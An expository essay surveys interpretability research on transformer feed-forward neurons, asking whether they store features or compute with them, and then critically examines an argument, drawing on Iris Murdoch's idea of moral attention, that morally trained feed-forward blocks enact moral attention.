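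Reliance on words is also a problem in *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026), which looks for neurons related to two ethical theories: deontology, which judges actions by duties, and utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. The researchers selected feed-forward neurons whose reading vectors resembled the output vector for the first token of each theory's name. For neurons matched only to the unwanted theory, they then reduced the input from attention heads relevant to both theories.

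This moved the models' answers towards the other theory. But to score the answers, Yuan and colleagues either classified an answer as utilitarian if it mentioned only utilitarianism, or compared the probabilities of the two theories' names. They also used the names to choose the neurons, so the intervention may have changed which theory the models named more than how the models reasoned. Yuan and colleagues report that a human evaluation supported the method.

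A probe can also recover a feature accurately even when removing the neurons thought to compute it has little effect. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) examined a two-layer transformer trained on the Moral Machine, a dataset of people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. A search for the neurons that compute the model's moral score selected 45 of the 256 in one feed-forward block. A classifier could recover the score from the block's output with about 95% accuracy, yet removing the 45 neurons lowered the model's agreement with its original scores only from 0.921 to 0.908.

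Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, instead looked at which neurons are prominent when a large model reads moral questions, using descriptions of the neurons generated by another AI system. Across 54 prompts, about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. These neurons ranked higher in variants of the trolley problem, where a person can sacrifice one life to save five, than in the other prompts. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions related to the setting, such as levers. The researchers did not intervene on any neurons, and they note that a small share of ethics-related neurons could still have a large effect.

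In the 14-model study, the researchers intervened on the 25 neurons in each layer whose responses differed most between moral pairs and other norms. They chose these neurons using half of the pairs and set them to their average activation on the other half. When the prompt didn't include the word "morally", this weakened the moral preference by 5 to 9% in four models, all from the Llama family, and changed the preference for other norms by no more than 2%. The other ten models showed no such specific effect.

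Even this small effect seems to depend more on the situation than on its moral character. On the pairs about seatbelts and similar cases, removing the same neurons affected the moral and prudential versions about equally. Only the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters showed a larger fall for the moral version, by one or two percentage points. The residual stream distinguishes the two versions well, but these neurons don't seem to account for that.

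There is stronger evidence that the blocks contain a general evaluation of good and bad. The researchers measured how each neuron's activity changed when an acceptable phrase became unacceptable. In the late layers of every model, the changes for moral pairs correlated with those for other norms at 0.70 to 0.94. When the prompt included "morally", removing the neurons with the most consistent changes weakened both kinds of judgment in 10 of the 14 models. Without that word, the results were mixed, and removing the neurons strengthened the preference for the better phrase in several of the larger models. These neurons respond across different norms, but the test used short English phrases and a fixed list of evaluative words. As with the arithmetic neurons, some of them may only promote the words that the researchers used to score the answer.

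## Storing features or computing with them

A neuron that fires on unacceptable phrases and raises the score of "wrong" could be an entry in a store or one step in a calculation. The difference is clearest between a table, which has answers only for the inputs it lists, and a rule, which also produces answers for other inputs. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 17, but long multiplication gives 221.

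### A rule in a single neuron

Suppose a is 1 if a text mentions France and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the text asks about a capital city and 0 otherwise. A neuron with the key (1, 1) and a bias of −1 computes ReLU(a + b − 1). This is the logical operation AND, because the neuron fires only when both properties are present.

| a | b | a + b − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
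| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To check whether two properties are both present, a lookup table needs four rows, while a neuron needs two weights and a bias. For 20 properties, the table needs 1,048,576 rows, while the neuron needs 20 weights and a bias of −19.

The rule depends on the −1, because without it the neuron would fire when only one property was present. In large models this threshold is not always a fixed number. According to *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), biases supply only 41 to 47% of the threshold in the model Phi-2, and the rest comes from a direction that the residual stream carries. When the input was a single token repeated many times, the stream's component in that direction fell from 6.8 to 0.9 at layer 8. The same neuron can therefore have a different threshold on unusual text.

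A block can also be a full lookup table, able to recover the subject, relation or answer of a fact from the other two. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs such a block with three neurons for each pair of a subject and an answer. Given the subject France and the relation "capital", the block scores the right answer at 4 and the others no higher than 1. With 200 countries and 200 cities, the construction takes 120,000 neurons, about six times as many as a block of Muse Glimmer has.

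The AND neuron is harder to classify than this construction. It is a rule, but we could also describe it as a table with one row, (1, 1), and a default output of zero. Both descriptions give the same output for all four inputs.

### When matches are approximate and values add up

*Locas* (2026) describes the feed-forward block as a "soft-lookup table", in which an input can partly match many memory slots and the block adds up their values. Few people who call the block a memory mean a table that requires exact matches.

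Adding up values already allows a block to do things that none of its entries describes. Take "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Two neurons can compute it:

output = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

For the input (1, 0), the first neuron contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. For (1, 1), the first contributes 2 and the second subtracts 2, which gives the correct answer of zero, though neither neuron represents that answer on its own. A researcher who examined each neuron separately would find that one responds when either property is present and the other only when both are, and could easily miss what they do together.

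Approximate matching also gives answers between the listed ones. Suppose a table lists the squares of 0, 1 and 2, and we join these points with straight lines. At 1.5 the line gives 2.5, while the true square is 2.25. Adding rows at 0.5 and 1.5 reduces the largest error from 0.25 to 0.0625. The method is unreliable past the last row. Extending the last line of the original table to 10 gives 28 instead of 100.

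An ordinary ReLU block with one input behaves much like this, since its output is made of straight segments. Gated blocks can do better. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026), whose title refers to Shazeer's remark about why gating works, points out that their output is made of quadratic curves. It finds that doubling the parameters cuts the error to a quarter in an ordinary block and to an eighth in a gated one. Two gated neurons with ReLU gates can compute a square exactly:

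x² = ReLU(x) × x + ReLU(−x) × (−x)

This is correct for 10 and for a million, although no one listed either number. We could still call each neuron a memory slot, but it holds a method for computing squares rather than any particular square.

We therefore can't tell from the block's formula whether it stores or computes. The theorem by Garcia and colleagues, which rewrites a block as a memory of examples, would also apply to a block that computes squares. We can still distinguish the two by how the block behaves on new inputs. A block that mostly looks things up should do well on inputs close to what it has learned and badly on those further away, and it should need more neurons as the number of cases grows. A block that has learned a rule should get cases right that resemble no particular training example, without needing extra neurons.

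Weak matches also complicate the lookup picture. In a directory, lines that don't match a name contribute nothing to the answer, but with a smooth activation function such as Swish, a neuron can contribute even when its key does not match. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) tested whether this matters by removing the negative scores of a small group of neurons. The model handled grammar less well, with the strongest effects from early layers. At least for these neurons, the negative scores carry information that the model uses.

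### Networks that learned a rule

The best-known example of a transformer that learned a rule is in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the count starts again from zero after 112. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training. At first it memorised those pairs and got the others wrong. Much later in training it began to answer nearly all the others correctly, which a table of the training pairs could not do.

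The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. A 12-hour clock shows the idea, with each hour worth 30 degrees. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, we add 150 degrees to 270, which gives 420, or 60 degrees after a full turn, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them with a standard identity:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

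For 9 and 5 o'clock, this is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each candidate answer C based on cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C is the correct sum. It does this at several frequencies, like clocks running at different speeds, and adds up the scores.

The identity requires multiplying two numbers, which a network can't do by adding up fixed multiples of its inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that attention and the feed-forward block do the multiplying, and that the output of most neurons is close to a product of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Removing the frequencies these neurons use ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did no harm. This is very strong evidence that a block can compute, but it comes from a tiny network trained on one task. The network also memorised its training pairs before it learned the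 rule, so its architecture allowed both memorising and computing.

Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, tested a task in which the input determines which operation the model has to carry out. Attention alone failed, and the model needed the non-linear feed-forward block. They found separate groups of neurons for different operations, such as summing numbers and taking their maximum. Disabling either group damaged its operation and left the other intact.

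It makes sense that such a task needs a non-linear step, because the sum a + b is linear but the maximum is not. The maximum is a + ReLU(b − a), which gives 5 for both (3, 5) and (5, 3). Suppose a cue s is 1 when the task calls for the maximum and 0 otherwise. For inputs between 0 and 100, a neuron computing ReLU(b − a − 100 × (1 − s)) then outputs 0 whenever the cue is absent. The failure of attention may not extend to other designs or tasks, because attention weights also depend on the input in a non-linear way and might be able to pick out the larger number.

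Rahman and colleagues describe the block both as a key-value memory and as a "dynamic computational engine". Their results are compatible with both descriptions if the block stores a set of operations. They also report that neurons in DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, specialise in categories such as nouns and verbs. This extends the finding of specialisation to real text, but responding to nouns is much simpler than choosing between two operations.

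A model trained on Sudoku-style puzzles is a clearer example of a stored rule. A "naked single" is an empty cell with only one possible digit left. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) identifies neurons in the model's last layer that respond to naked singles in particular cells. The researchers took 1,000 positions that the model had not seen in training, each with two naked singles, and set the neurons for one of the two cells to their average activation. The correct digit's score for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability fell by 0.59. The correct digit's score for the other cell rose by only 0.66.

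These neurons are separate enough to count as entries in a store, since disabling one cell's neurons barely affects the other cell. But they hold a rule that works on new boards. Earlier layers had already ranked the correct digit first, and the neurons in the last layer made the model commit to it. The arithmetic neurons described earlier also respond to patterns that cover many problems.

### Whether values point with or against their keys

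On the usual memory view, a neuron recognises a concept and adds something related to it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* describes one version, where the block is a "knowledge retrieval module" and each value is a feature vector. One would then naturally expect many values to point in roughly the same direction as their keys, or at least not away from them.

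In *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, published in October 2026, Oh, Ahn and Yu tested how keys and values relate in trained models. They trained models with 29 million, 124 million and 405 million parameters on web text, and also measured several released ones. For each neuron they worked out the direction in which a small change to the stream would most increase the neuron's activation, and averaged it over a sample of text. They then took the dot product with the neuron's value:

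pairing = average reading direction · value

The neuron is opposed if the result is negative, meaning that it writes against whatever made it fire, and amplifying if the result is positive. Ignoring normalisation, the reading direction of an active ReLU neuron is its key.

The key and value of the third neuron in the worked example form an opposed pair. The key is (1, 1) and the value is (−1, 0), so their dot product is −1 and the angle between them is 135 degrees. On the input (2, 1), the neuron's score is 3 − 2 = 1, and it writes (−1, 0). Adding only this contribution to the stream gives (1, 1), which would lower the score to 2 − 2 = 0, so the neuron removes exactly the excess that made it fire. The neuron runs only once in a forward pass, but neurons with similar keys in later blocks receive the reduced stream. The first two neurons are neither opposed nor amplifying, because their keys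 and values are at right angles.

In the three 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons were opposed, up from half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each block with the largest absolute pairing values, 98.5% were opposed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already measured the angle between keys and values and found that most of the neurons that fire often were nearly opposed. Oh and colleagues note that the earlier study did not explain this.

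Some neurons show opposition by lowering the scores of words related to those they respond to. In small models trained on books, some neurons respond to female names and titles and lower the scores of "her" and "she". In models trained on children's stories, some respond to words about eating and lower the scores of "eat", "ate", "hungry" and "food". A memory that retrieved related concepts would raise those scores. The pattern is not always this clear. One neuron in a larger model responds to words such as "algae", "bacteria" and "hemoglobin", and most strongly promotes "them", "the" and "a".

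### Shuffling keys and values

A neuron's key and value could be two unrelated vectors that happen to share a position in the weights. To test this, Oh and colleagues kept all the keys and values of a block but shuffled which value belonged to which key. A measure based only on the keys, or only on the values, can't detect such a shuffle.

They therefore used the matrix J, whose entry in row i and column j gives how much the i-th number of the block's output changes when the j-th number of the stream changes slightly. From this they computed a symmetry score:

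symmetry = (sum of Jᵢⱼ × Jⱼᵢ) / (sum of Jᵢⱼ²)

For a block with a single active neuron, the score is the squared cosine of the angle between key and value. The third toy neuron would score 0.5 on its own. A neuron scores 1 whether its value points in the same direction as its key or in the opposite direction, so the test can detect that the two are related but not whether the relationship is positive or negative.

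Every trained model scored higher than all 999 of its shuffled versions, while untrained models scored within the shuffled range. Combining the keys of one trained model with the values of another gave a score close to that of a shuffled block. In the released Pythia models, the typical block also scored above its shuffled average, by 0.12 to 0.25 depending on the model's size, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training therefore fits a neuron's key and value to each other.

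Oh and colleagues also found this fit in a simple network trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits, and in language models trained on text with all its words in random order, so it isn't special to language. The strongly opposed neurons did not appear in the models trained on randomly ordered text. They did appear when the researchers shuffled the text in chunks of 32 tokens, keeping the order within each chunk, so the opposition seems to depend on patterns over short stretches of text.

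The researchers also shuffled the values partway through training in their smallest models, then resumed training. Each value moved towards the one its new key had been paired with in an undisturbed run, while the keys hardly changed. When they shuffled the keys instead, the values again changed to match their new keys. This is largely because a value changes only in response to the positions where its neuron fires, as in the first section's training example, so the key determines which errors the value can learn to correct.

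The regrowth was only partial. After the three earlier shuffles, the values ended with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to 0.6 to those of the undisturbed run, yet the models predicted text almost equally well. After the latest shuffle, the model had too little training left to recover fully. A model can therefore learn to predict text almost as well with other pairings if it has enough training left to adjust.

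### What the neurons contribute to

Oh and colleagues then classified all 294,912 neurons in the three larger models by what makes them fire, how they affect later blocks and how they change the scores of possible next words. They counted a neuron as clearly changing those scores if its direct effect exceeded a quarter of the gap between the top two words' scores. Language models assigned the final labels, and another language model's labels matched the broad category for 92% of a sample.

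About 71% of neurons act mainly through later blocks. They write against their own reading direction, neurons in the following blocks respond to the change, and they have little direct effect on the next word. About 8% clearly change the next-word scores, and five in six of these are in the last quarter of the blocks. Another 10% change the scores slightly, and nearly 8% deal with particular material such as numbers, dates and citations.

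The figure of one in twelve depends on the threshold the researchers chose. Including the neurons for numbers and similar material, 10.6% exceeded the threshold of 0.25. The share would have been 16.8% with a threshold of 0.2 and 7.0% with 0.3. Most neurons fall short at all three thresholds, which supports the earlier warning that vocabulary projection can miss what a neuron writes for later blocks.

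A neuron's effect on later blocks is also spread widely. About 1,800 of the 4,096 neurons in the next block respond to a typical neuron's output. Four blocks later, the effect is about three fifths of what it would be without interference from the blocks in between, and twelve blocks later it is a fifth. So an entry's meaning depends partly on many neurons elsewhere in the model, and we can't fully determine it from the entry alone.

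The labels offer little support for the idea that feed-forward blocks mainly store abstract features. The largest class, about 29% of neurons, has triggers labelled opaque. About 5% of neurons are classed as responding to topics and passing that information to later blocks. These shares come from models that are small by current standards, and assigning each neuron to a single class may hide some of what it does.

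Researchers don't yet know why so many neurons write against their keys. The neurons may be removing information that the model has already used, as the examples about eating might suggest, or they may be keeping the stream from growing too far in some direction. The second explanation has some support. Removing the part of each value that lies along its reading direction raised the error enormously, but most of the increase came from one direction that many neurons in a block share. Removing only the shared part, one block at a time, raised the loss by about 6 nats in total (a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms), while removing only the part specific to each neuron raised it by less than 0.4. Much of the opposition's benefit to the model may therefore come from a general damping that has little to do with particular concepts.

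An opposed neuron can also raise the score of the correct next word. Among the strongest opposed neurons, 167 of 381 in one of the larger models raised it on average, as did 177 of 243 in the released model OLMo-1B.

### Gated neurons that strengthen or weaken

The 405-million-parameter models have ordinary neurons, while most current models have gated ones with two reading vectors. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze sorted gated neurons into six classes by the angles between their weight vectors. They counted two vectors as aligned if the cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In their running example, one direction in the stream represents "review" as the next word, and another represents a prediction of a verb.

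| Class | Value compared with "in" vector | Value compared with gate vector | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Aligned | Detects "review" and adds more of it |
| Depletion | Opposite direction | Aligned | Detects "review" and reduces it |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Near a right angle | Adds more "review" if the model expects a verb |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite direction | Near a right angle | Reduces "review" if the model expects a verb |
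| Proportional change | Near a right angle | Aligned | Adds "review" if the model expects a verb, reduces it if not |
| Orthogonal output | Near a right angle | Near a right angle | Writes something other than what it detects |

The conditional classes resemble the AND neuron. A gated neuron whose ReLU gate reads a and whose "in" vector reads b computes ReLU(a) × b, which is 1 only when both are 1, and it needs no bias to do this. Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose two reading vectors are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking, because the neuron responds strongly only when two separate signs of the concept are present.

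In all 12 models they examined, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, values tended to point in a similar direction to the "in" vector in the early and middle layers and in the opposite direction in the last layers. They suggest that the early neurons enrich the model's representation of a concept, which is one of the first steps in recalling a fact. This fits the memory view much better than a block in which most neurons write against their keys would.

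The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by their weights alone. In the first block of OLMo-1B, a gated model, only one neuron in 200 is opposed according to its weights. When Oh and colleagues measured how the neurons respond to real text, 199 in 200 were opposed. The gates in that block are slightly negative most of the time, and a negative gate reverses the sign of what the neuron writes. Some of the apparent enrichment in early layers may therefore work in the opposite direction on real text. How common this is in larger models is uncertain.

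One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B should weaken what it detects, judging by its weights, but it can also strengthen "again" when the stream already points that way. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined this neuron in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons. Its value promotes "again", and its two reading vectors both point away from "again". If the stream points slightly towards "again", both scores might be −1. Swish then turns the gate's score into about −0.27, and multiplying this by −1 gives 0.27, so the neuron adds a little more "again". In the texts, both scores were negative about 17% of the time, and the strongest of these cases often came where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once".

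The pattern was unclear or different for the other combinations of signs. The gate was positive and the other score negative in 68% of cases, and the strongest examples came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". One neuron with one value therefore seems to have at least two functions. A researcher who recorded only its largest positive and negative activations would have missed the link with "again".

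In a follow-up, *Weakening Neurons*, Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2026) sort gated neurons more simply, into strengthening and weakening ones. They compare the angle between a neuron's reading and writing vectors with the angles in mismatched pairs, taking the sign of the gate into account. According to the paper's title, weakening neurons have "outsize influence". If so, neurons that reduce what they detect are important in gated models too, even where they are a minority.

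### What a defender of the memory view can answer

A neuron can still act as a memory when its value points away from its key. A telephone number doesn't resemble the subscriber's name, and an entry that links Ireland to Dublin needn't write more "Ireland". An opposed value can also carry other content. The third toy neuron's value, (−1, 0), is the sum of (−0.5, −0.5), which points directly against its key, and (−0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to it. Half of the value's squared length therefore comes from a part that doesn't cancel the input. Many of the 83% may be far less opposed than this, since any angle above 90 degrees counts as opposed.

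The regrowth of shuffled values even fits the memory view rather well. Training seems to write into each value whatever is useful when its key matches, which is roughly what it means to store something under an address. A defender of the memory view can also accept that most neurons write for later blocks, because one lookup can supply the address for the next. The view also has practical uses. *Locas* adds new key-value pairs to a block while the model is running, which would be hard to motivate without thinking of neurons as slots.

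These replies defend the idea that a block associates a condition with a response, but not the simpler picture in which it finds a concept and adds it to the output. In the models that Oh and colleagues trained, most neurons reduce part of what they detect, and few have a clear direct effect on the next word. Anyone defending the storage view must also count rules as stored entries, since the Sudoku neurons and the modular addition network handle inputs that were never in their training data. Storing and computing are then no longer competing descriptions, because any trained network stores its rules in its weights. Naganna and colleagues describe arithmetic neurons as key-value memories in this sense, while studying how those neurons calculate.

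Saying that a block stores an abstract feature is then a much weaker claim than it seemed. A block may store the means to detect danger and respond to it without storing a description of danger that we could look up. It might respond by raising the score of a word, cancelling part of the signal, or changing the input of a neuron ten layers later. Much of the evidence for readable features comes from transcoders. Oh and colleagues point out that no one has yet tested whether a transcoder's units also write against what activates them. If they don't, transcoders may make blocks look more like stores of concepts than they are.

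## Murdoch's account of moral attention and the claim built on it

In her 1962 essay "The Idea of Perfection", Iris Murdoch (1919–1999), who taught philosophy at Oxford, argued that people do much of their moral work in how they look at one another, before they choose or act. She was opposing a view common among philosophers of the time, that a person's inner life matters morally only when it leads to a choice or an action. She called this moral work attention, which is different from the attention in a transformer layer. She took the word from the French philosopher Simone Weil and described it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

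### A mother-in-law looks again

Murdoch's main example concerns a mother-in-law, M, and her daughter-in-law, D. M thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds D good-hearted but vulgar, undignified, noisy and "tiresomely juvenile", though she hides this and always treats D well. Then she begins to doubt her opinion and tells herself, "I may be snobbish. I am certainly jealous. Let me look again." Over time she comes to see D as spontaneous instead of undignified, and "refreshingly simple" instead of vulgar. Murdoch adds that D may have moved away or died, so M has no chance to treat her differently. Murdoch believes M has still done something morally good, which must then lie in how she now sees D.

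The example contains five conditions, and a machine would need some counterpart of each to do what M does. One is that the object, D, stays the same. She has not become more polite or dignified, so her behaviour can't explain why M's view of her has changed.

M's change is also an inner activity, in which she makes an effort and her view alters gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* describes several ways this effort can fail. A person may not notice that someone deserves a second look, may be too self-absorbed to take one, or may look again and still see the other person unfairly.

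The change begins with self-criticism. This is awkward for Murdoch, who elsewhere warns against attending to oneself and calls the "fat relentless ego" the enemy in moral life. Mole (2006), in *Attention, Self and The Sovereignty of Good*, points out that M discovers her snobbery by attending to herself. Mole's solution is to treat morally important states of mind as ways of being involved with the world, not as private events that a person inspects by looking inward. Either way, M looks again for her own reasons, without anyone correcting her or rewarding her for a kinder opinion.

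M also changes the concepts she applies. Words such as "vulgar" and "spontaneous" both describe and evaluate a person. Murdoch thinks the new words reflect a deeper change in M, though she admits that M might seem merely to have swapped one set of words for another. Katsafanas (2024), in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, connects this with Murdoch's remark that we understand courage differently at forty than at twenty. We use the same word at both ages but understand it more deeply at forty.

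Finally, M's new view has to fit what D is really like. Murdoch supposes that M is not deluding herself and that M's later view is accurate, though she accepts that a real M could be wrong. Katsafanas is less convinced, since the example gives no reason to think the later view is more accurate, and impartial observers might agree with the earlier one. Murdoch writes that M is trying to see D "justly and lovingly" as well as accurately.

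Accuracy alone is not enough. Julius King, a character in one of Murdoch's novels, is very perceptive about other people's vanity and uses this knowledge to harm them. A change of view is not enough either. Katsafanas imagines a man who reads misogynist websites out of boredom and gradually comes to see a harmless colleague as oppressive. Like M's change, his is inward, gradual and conceptual, and the colleague has stayed the same. It differs from M's because it makes him less fair to the colleague.

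### Seeing or judging

Murdoch describes moral attention in terms of sight, and philosophers disagree about how literally to take this. R. M. Hare, one of the Oxford philosophers she opposed, thought that people share the facts and then choose the principles by which to judge them. On this account, M would see the same D as before and judge her differently.

Bergqvist (2019), in *Companions in Love*, reads Murdoch as saying that experience itself can be evaluative, because a person's concepts shape what they perceive. Similarly, someone who can read usually sees a word on a sign at once, without first seeing shapes and working out what they spell. Katsafanas describes watching the film *The Goonies* as a child and again as a parent. The second time, some of the characters came across as stereotypes without any need for reflection.

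Katsafanas nevertheless stays neutral on whether such changes happen in perception or in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attention in Murdoch's sense as both cognitive and perceptual, and notes that she does not try to work out how the two are related.

The example suggests a loose sense of "perception". If D is dead, M can only remember and think about her, and Murdoch allows for this by writing that M "observes D or at least reflects deliberately about D". This loose sense makes it easier to apply Murdoch's idea to a language model, which has no eyes but represents the people described in its input. It also makes the comparison less striking, because a change in how a model represents someone need not resemble a change in what anyone sees.

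### Attention as a link between structure and process

Developers usually try to make models moral by training them further on human feedback or on collections of moral judgments, such as the 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations used for a system called Delphi. Bombaerts and colleagues consider these methods too static and want to complement them by building moral processing into the model's design. They use Murdoch's theory as an illustration and do not present it as the only option or the most promising one.

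The framework of Bombaerts and colleagues combines two theories. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described a system's structure as a set of constraints on what can happen next. The psychologist Michael Posner divided human attention into alerting (being ready for something), orienting (selecting what matters) and executive control (resolving conflicts and staying on task). Bombaerts and colleagues define attention as the function that connects a system's structure with its ongoing process. In a language model, the structure is the learned set of relations that makes some continuations more likely than others, and the process is generating one token after another. Learning is the system's capacity to reorganise itself, including its structure.

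They then match each element of the framework with something in a language model and something in Murdoch.

| Element | In a language model | In Murdoch's account |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The vector space and its learned constraints | The background of concepts and habits behind a person's judgments |
| Attention | Selecting relevant tokens | The just and loving gaze |
| Alerting | Query vectors | A disturbance in M's settled picture of D |
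| Orienting | Key vectors | "Let me look again" |
| Executing | Value vectors | "Spontaneous" replaces "undignified" |
| Learning | Gradient descent | The slow work of seeing people more justly |

The queries, keys and values in the table belong to the attention part of a transformer layer. The model compares one position's query with the keys of the available positions, and how well each key matches determines how much of that position's value the model passes on. These keys and values are different from those of feed-forward neurons, and the table has no entry for the feed-forward block.

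The comparison also leaves out the order of events in Murdoch's example. M begins to doubt herself, then looks again, and only later finds new words for D. A transformer computes the query, key and value for a position in parallel from the same vector, and repeats this in every layer. Bombaerts and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one pairing of these vectors with stages of attention needs further analysis.

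### Loving attention vectors

Their most concrete proposal is a set of "loving attention vectors", which rely on the same arithmetic as the familiar example of "king" and "queen". To capture M's change from one word to another, they subtract the vector for the old word from the vector for the new one:

shift from noisy to gay = vector("gay") − vector("noisy")

They do the same for the other three pairs of words in the example and take the average of the four shifts. Adding this average to the vector for a person should then give roughly the vector for that person seen with loving attention:

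vector(person) + average shift ≈ vector(person, seen lovingly)

Bombaerts and colleagues illustrate the idea with a graph they label fictitious, and they report no measured vectors. Some invented numbers show how the calculation works.

| Old word | Vector | New word | Vector | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noisy | (3, −1) | gay | (3, 2) | (0, 3) |
| vulgar | (1, −2) | refreshingly simple | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) |
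| undignified | (2, −1) | spontaneous | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| tiresome juvenile | (4, −2) | delightfully youthful | (4, 2) | (0, 4) |

The average shift is (0, 3). If D's vector is (2, −1), adding the shift moves it to (2, 2), which is much closer to "spontaneous" than to "undignified".

An addition like this could change what a feed-forward block does without changing its weights. Suppose a neuron has the key (0, 1) and a bias of −1. On D's original vector its score is −1 − 1 = −2, so with ReLU it outputs 0. On the shifted vector its score is 2 − 1 = 1, so it outputs 1. Leaving aside normalisation, adding the shift has the same effect on this neuron as raising its bias from −1 to 2. In the experiment described earlier, adding moral directions to the residual stream changed models' answers to a questionnaire, which also suggests that the method could influence a real model.

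The method's weakness is that it shifts everyone by the same vector. It would move a violent dictator from (1, −3) to (1, 0), just as it moved D from (2, −1) to (2, 2). M might have looked again and found that D really was vulgar, but adding a fixed vector can never produce that result. The method therefore imitates M's change of concepts without requiring her new view to fit what D is actually like. Bombaerts and colleagues expect a simple average to be too crude. A better version might make the shift depend on what the text says about the person, but it would then need a way to tell a fair reinterpretation from a merely flattering one.

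The example words also cause practical problems. Murdoch used "gay" to mean cheerful, but in recent text the word usually refers to sexual orientation, so its vector would include much that is unrelated to D. "Refreshingly simple" is a phrase and would usually need more than one token vector. Researchers could avoid both problems by taking vectors from whole sentences, at a layer where attention has already added the context.

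Bombaerts and colleagues also suggest several ways to train such changes into a model. Developers could collect pairs of responses to the same situation, one dismissive and one generous, and reward the model for the generous one. They could add adapters (small trainable modules) that steer the model's attention towards signs of vulnerability. They could also change the loss function to penalise morally insensitive answers more heavily, which the authors expect would gradually reshape the model's vector space.

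### The sentence about the feed-forward block

In their passage on learning, Bombaerts and colleagues compare gradient descent with Murdoch's idea of moral progress. They then write that the feed-forward block, "traditionally a transformer of abstract features", "now enacts" moral attention. In Murdoch's account, moral attention is an inward movement, which they describe as "a silent reshaping of perception". They add in the next sentence that machine learning becomes moral learning when "perception, representation, and responsibility align".

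They do not say that the block stores abstract features. A transformer of features, in the ordinary sense of "transformer", takes in some features and outputs others. This is close to viewing the block as a step in a computation, and it avoids most of the objections to treating neurons as separate entries. An earlier passage fits this reading because it describes the blocks as combining the information attention gathered into new representations and determining what to "retain, reshape, or discard".

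The word "now" is harder to interpret. It could refer to today's models or to a model trained in the proposed way. The second reading is more charitable, and it fits the sentence's place in a passage about learning. It also fits the earlier passage, which describes something nobody has built yet. There, a moral multilayer perceptron "would" turn perceptual input into morally resonant meaning, and recognition of another person's humanity or pain "would no longer be incidental". On this reading, experiments on existing models can't refute the claim directly. They can only show whether such training could change feed-forward blocks in the right way.

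### The argument in steps

The passages around the sentence suggest an argument for it with four premises, though Bombaerts and colleagues do not set one out formally. Each premise depends on the feed-forward block being a store, a transformation or some mixture of the two.

| | Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward blocks hold or transform abstract features. | A store if they hold features, a transformation if they transform them |
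| 2 | These features are how the model takes in its input. | A transformation, because the features must be active while the model processes a text |
| 3 | Changing these features changes what the model perceives. | A transformation, plus something that lasts if the change is to outlive a single text |
| 4 | Training with a moral aim makes this change a case of moral attention. | Weights that keep what the model has learned |

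The conclusion is that a feed-forward block trained with a moral aim enacts moral attention.

No step in the argument requires a store in the strict sense described earlier. The lasting part could be the weights, which every trained network has. The argument would work equally well whether a block spread each feature over thousands of neurons or had one neuron per feature. So even if the strict storage view were true, it would support only the version of premise 1 in which blocks hold features, and the other three premises would still need their own evidence.

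Whether the features are abstract matters more than whether the blocks store them. If a block responds to words such as "vulgar" instead of to unfairness towards a person, training it could teach the model little more than to choose kinder words. M would then have swapped one set of words for another, which is the interpretation Murdoch rejects. This is a real concern because the supposedly moral features described earlier responded mostly to the word "morally", although nearly all of them came from the residual stream and not from the blocks.

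Premises 2 and 3 depend on what counts as perception in a language model. In the loose sense suggested by Murdoch's example, the model may only need to represent a person differently in a way that affects what it does next. A stricter sense would require something like experience, which the authors do not claim the model has.

The first three premises are also morally neutral. They would apply equally to a model trained to write advertisements, since its blocks would also transform features and its representations would change with training. They also apply to Katsafanas's man with the misogynist websites. Only premise 4 distinguishes moral attention from any other change in what a system represents, so the argument depends mostly on that premise.

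The authors support this premise by pointing out that gradient descent and Murdoch's moral progress both proceed in small steps, under uncertainty and with unpredictable results. They call the analogy "quite strong". But learning to type or to play chess also proceeds in small steps with uncertain results. To show that a particular kind of training resembles moral attention, we would need similarities that these other kinds of learning don't share, such as M's own reasons for looking again and her effort to be fair to D. When a loss function penalises insensitive answers, its designers have chosen the direction of training.

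### The authors' reservations and the 2026 follow-up

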